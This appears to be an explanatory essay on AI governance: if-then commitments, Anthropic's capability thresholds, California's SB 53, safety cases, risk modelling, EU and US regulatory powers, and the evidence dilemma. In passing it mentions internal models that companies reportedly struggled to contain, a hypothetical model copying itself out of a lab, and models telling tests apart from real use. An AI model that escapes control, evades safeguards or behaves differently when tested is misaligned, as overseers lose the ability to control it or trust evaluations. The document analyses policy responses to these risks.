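AI companies' best-known way of acting early is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a specific precaution once a model reaches a set threshold of capability or risk. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to keep ordinary users from easily getting that help. People who disagree about whether AI will ever become that dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does.

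Anthropic acted on such a commitment in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It added stronger defences against misuse and theft of the model's weights without waiting for an attack or for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that searches for ways round the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic wanted its own search to match or exceed the combined results of hundreds of outsiders who could earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. It says it achieved this in October, but it set the goal and judged the result itself. It later promised to find, by January 2027, a better way to test its defences.

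California's SB 53 gives these commitments some legal force. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that includes its thresholds, and the state can punish it if it doesn't. But the developer can still weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

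Anthropic reaches another of its thresholds when help from AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, as Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Faster progress leaves people less time to find and correct mistakes, so this threshold is meant to warn of danger before any particular model does harm.

On 2 November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which said that the company might soon meet the threshold. Three days later, METR published its estimate that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

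On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Both statements could be true, because one was about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole.

Using expected progress makes the threshold more useful as a warning. Suppose a company measures its progress every six months and its pace doubles on 1 January. If it waits for the next measurement, it will act in July, by which time it will have made as much progress as it used to make in a year. A forecast could let it prepare before January. Forecasts can be wrong, but in this case METR's measurements were consistent with the forecast.

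The announcement of 10 November warned investors and the public of a danger but did not halt Anthropic's work. The company's shares began trading nine days later, and its newest models stayed on sale. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. A new version in February 2026 dropped that firm promise and treated the strictest precautions largely as steps for the whole industry to take together.

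Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's first prospectus as saying that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow frontier AI development unilaterally. He also thinks the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, which it believes it must do to keep up with its rivals. If he is right, the threshold marks both a danger and a commercial goal, which gives the company a strong reason to choose a mild precaution.

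Anthropic could reply that pausing alone would only hand the lead to less careful companies. This is a real difficulty, and it makes one company's commitment weakest when the precaution requires the greatest sacrifice. Mengesha (2026) adds in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' policies barely cover what organisations should do together if prevention fails. For example, a model might copy itself out of a laboratory and then fail to improve itself, so that nobody knew how dangerous it was.

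Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments would file their plans for such events. A company that did not follow its plan could forfeit a bond. The registry would let officials find conflicting plans before an emergency, but it would work only if a public authority could tell whether a trigger had occurred. At present, the companies hold most of that information.

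### Safety cases and risk models

British offshore operators have had to write safety cases since the Piper Alpha disaster, and researchers have adapted the practice to AI. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four main arguments a developer could use to show that a system is safe enough: the system cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it from causing one, it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe.

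The easiest safety argument to test is that a model lacks the ability to do harm, and this was METR's main reason for thinking the risk from Anthropic's models was low. Once models are too capable for that argument, a developer has to show either that its controls would work even if a model looked for ways around them, or that the model would behave well when it had a real opportunity to do harm.

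A persuasive safety case can also leave out a danger that nobody considered. Touzet and colleagues therefore want developers to start with risk models, which estimate how likely and how severe each path to harm is, and use them to support the safety case. Developers mostly publish scores on tests of what an AI model can do, which are only one input to such an estimate.

Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. Suppose also that, on average, 1% get past its safeguards and 5% have the skill to make a working weapon with its help. Multiplying these numbers gives 0.05 attacks a year, or one every 20 years. A test of the model's knowledge of biology would help estimate only the 5%.

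The multiplication also assumes that people's chance of getting past the safeguards is unrelated to their skill. Suppose only ten of the 100 people pose any threat, and each has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 50% chance of then succeeding. The averages across all 100 are still 1% and 5%, but the expected number of attacks is 0.5 a year (10 × 0.1 × 0.5), ten times as many. These figures are invented, but they show why Touzet and colleagues insist that developers model how the steps depend on one another.

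Under one proposal, developers would model the risks, independent experts would check the work, and a regulator would compare the result with a limit set in advance. Nobody has yet set such a limit for AI. Nuclear regulators have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, whereas an AI risk model would rely heavily on expert judgement. Such a model could still help people find a missing safeguard, even if the final probability was rough.

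### Who could stop a model

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

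If the report is accurate, the companies' caution may already be keeping dangerous models from the public. But Anthropic acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI's July incident happened during an internal test. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but it gives no official the power to stop that use.

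President Trump and technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which would settle what the auditors should check, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could ignore an auditor's warning without breaking the law.

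In Europe, a developer that signs the Code must send the AI Office a safety report before it puts a model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes later changes that strengthened the AI Office's powers over systems that companies build on their own models.

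Europe could therefore take a model off its market before it did harm there. But a recall comes after release and would not stop the developer from using the model internally in California. It would also do little if the model's weights had already been available for anyone to download.

Three major proposals in Congress would go further. According to Transformer's *The Strongest AI Bills Yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

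| Proposal | How it could prevent harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government could block a model it found dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | A developer might use the model internally before seeking approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside companies, and officials could require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

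The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with dangers that arise during development, because evaluators inside a company could see a model before its release. It would also act after harm occurs, by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. But most of the measures would not begin for 18 months. If AI progress continues at twice its old pace, that delay would bring as much progress as three years did before. None of the three proposals was law as of 4 December 2026.

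### The evidence dilemma

Officials who use any of these powers early will have to act on incomplete evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written with the help of more than 100 experts, calls this the evidence dilemma. AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

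Tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. The report also notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed before release. More testing of the same kind would not necessarily reveal it.

Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger evidence before governments impose drastic restrictions, while Yudkowsky and Soares think governments already know enough to halt the development of more capable AI. They disagree mainly about whether people could recover from waiting too long.

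Other researchers want governments to produce the missing evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a high standard of proof can become an excuse for delay, as it did for tobacco companies. It argues that regulation should aim first to help people find and study the risks. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) puts more emphasis on basing policy on sound evidence, but also recommends testing before release, greater openness and legal protection for outside researchers.

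This middle position is persuasive for measures that impose little burden. A government can require reports of near misses without proof that a catastrophe is coming, just as it can require flight recorders without proof that a plane will crash. The position also addresses the problem that the companies have most of the evidence.

Expensive measures are harder to justify in this way, and better evidence may not settle whether to impose them. For example, METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but it did not think the company had confidently ruled out misalignment. Those models could stay on the market under a rule that allows release unless someone shows that a model is dangerous, but the same evidence might have kept them off the market if companies had to show that a model was safe before releasing it.
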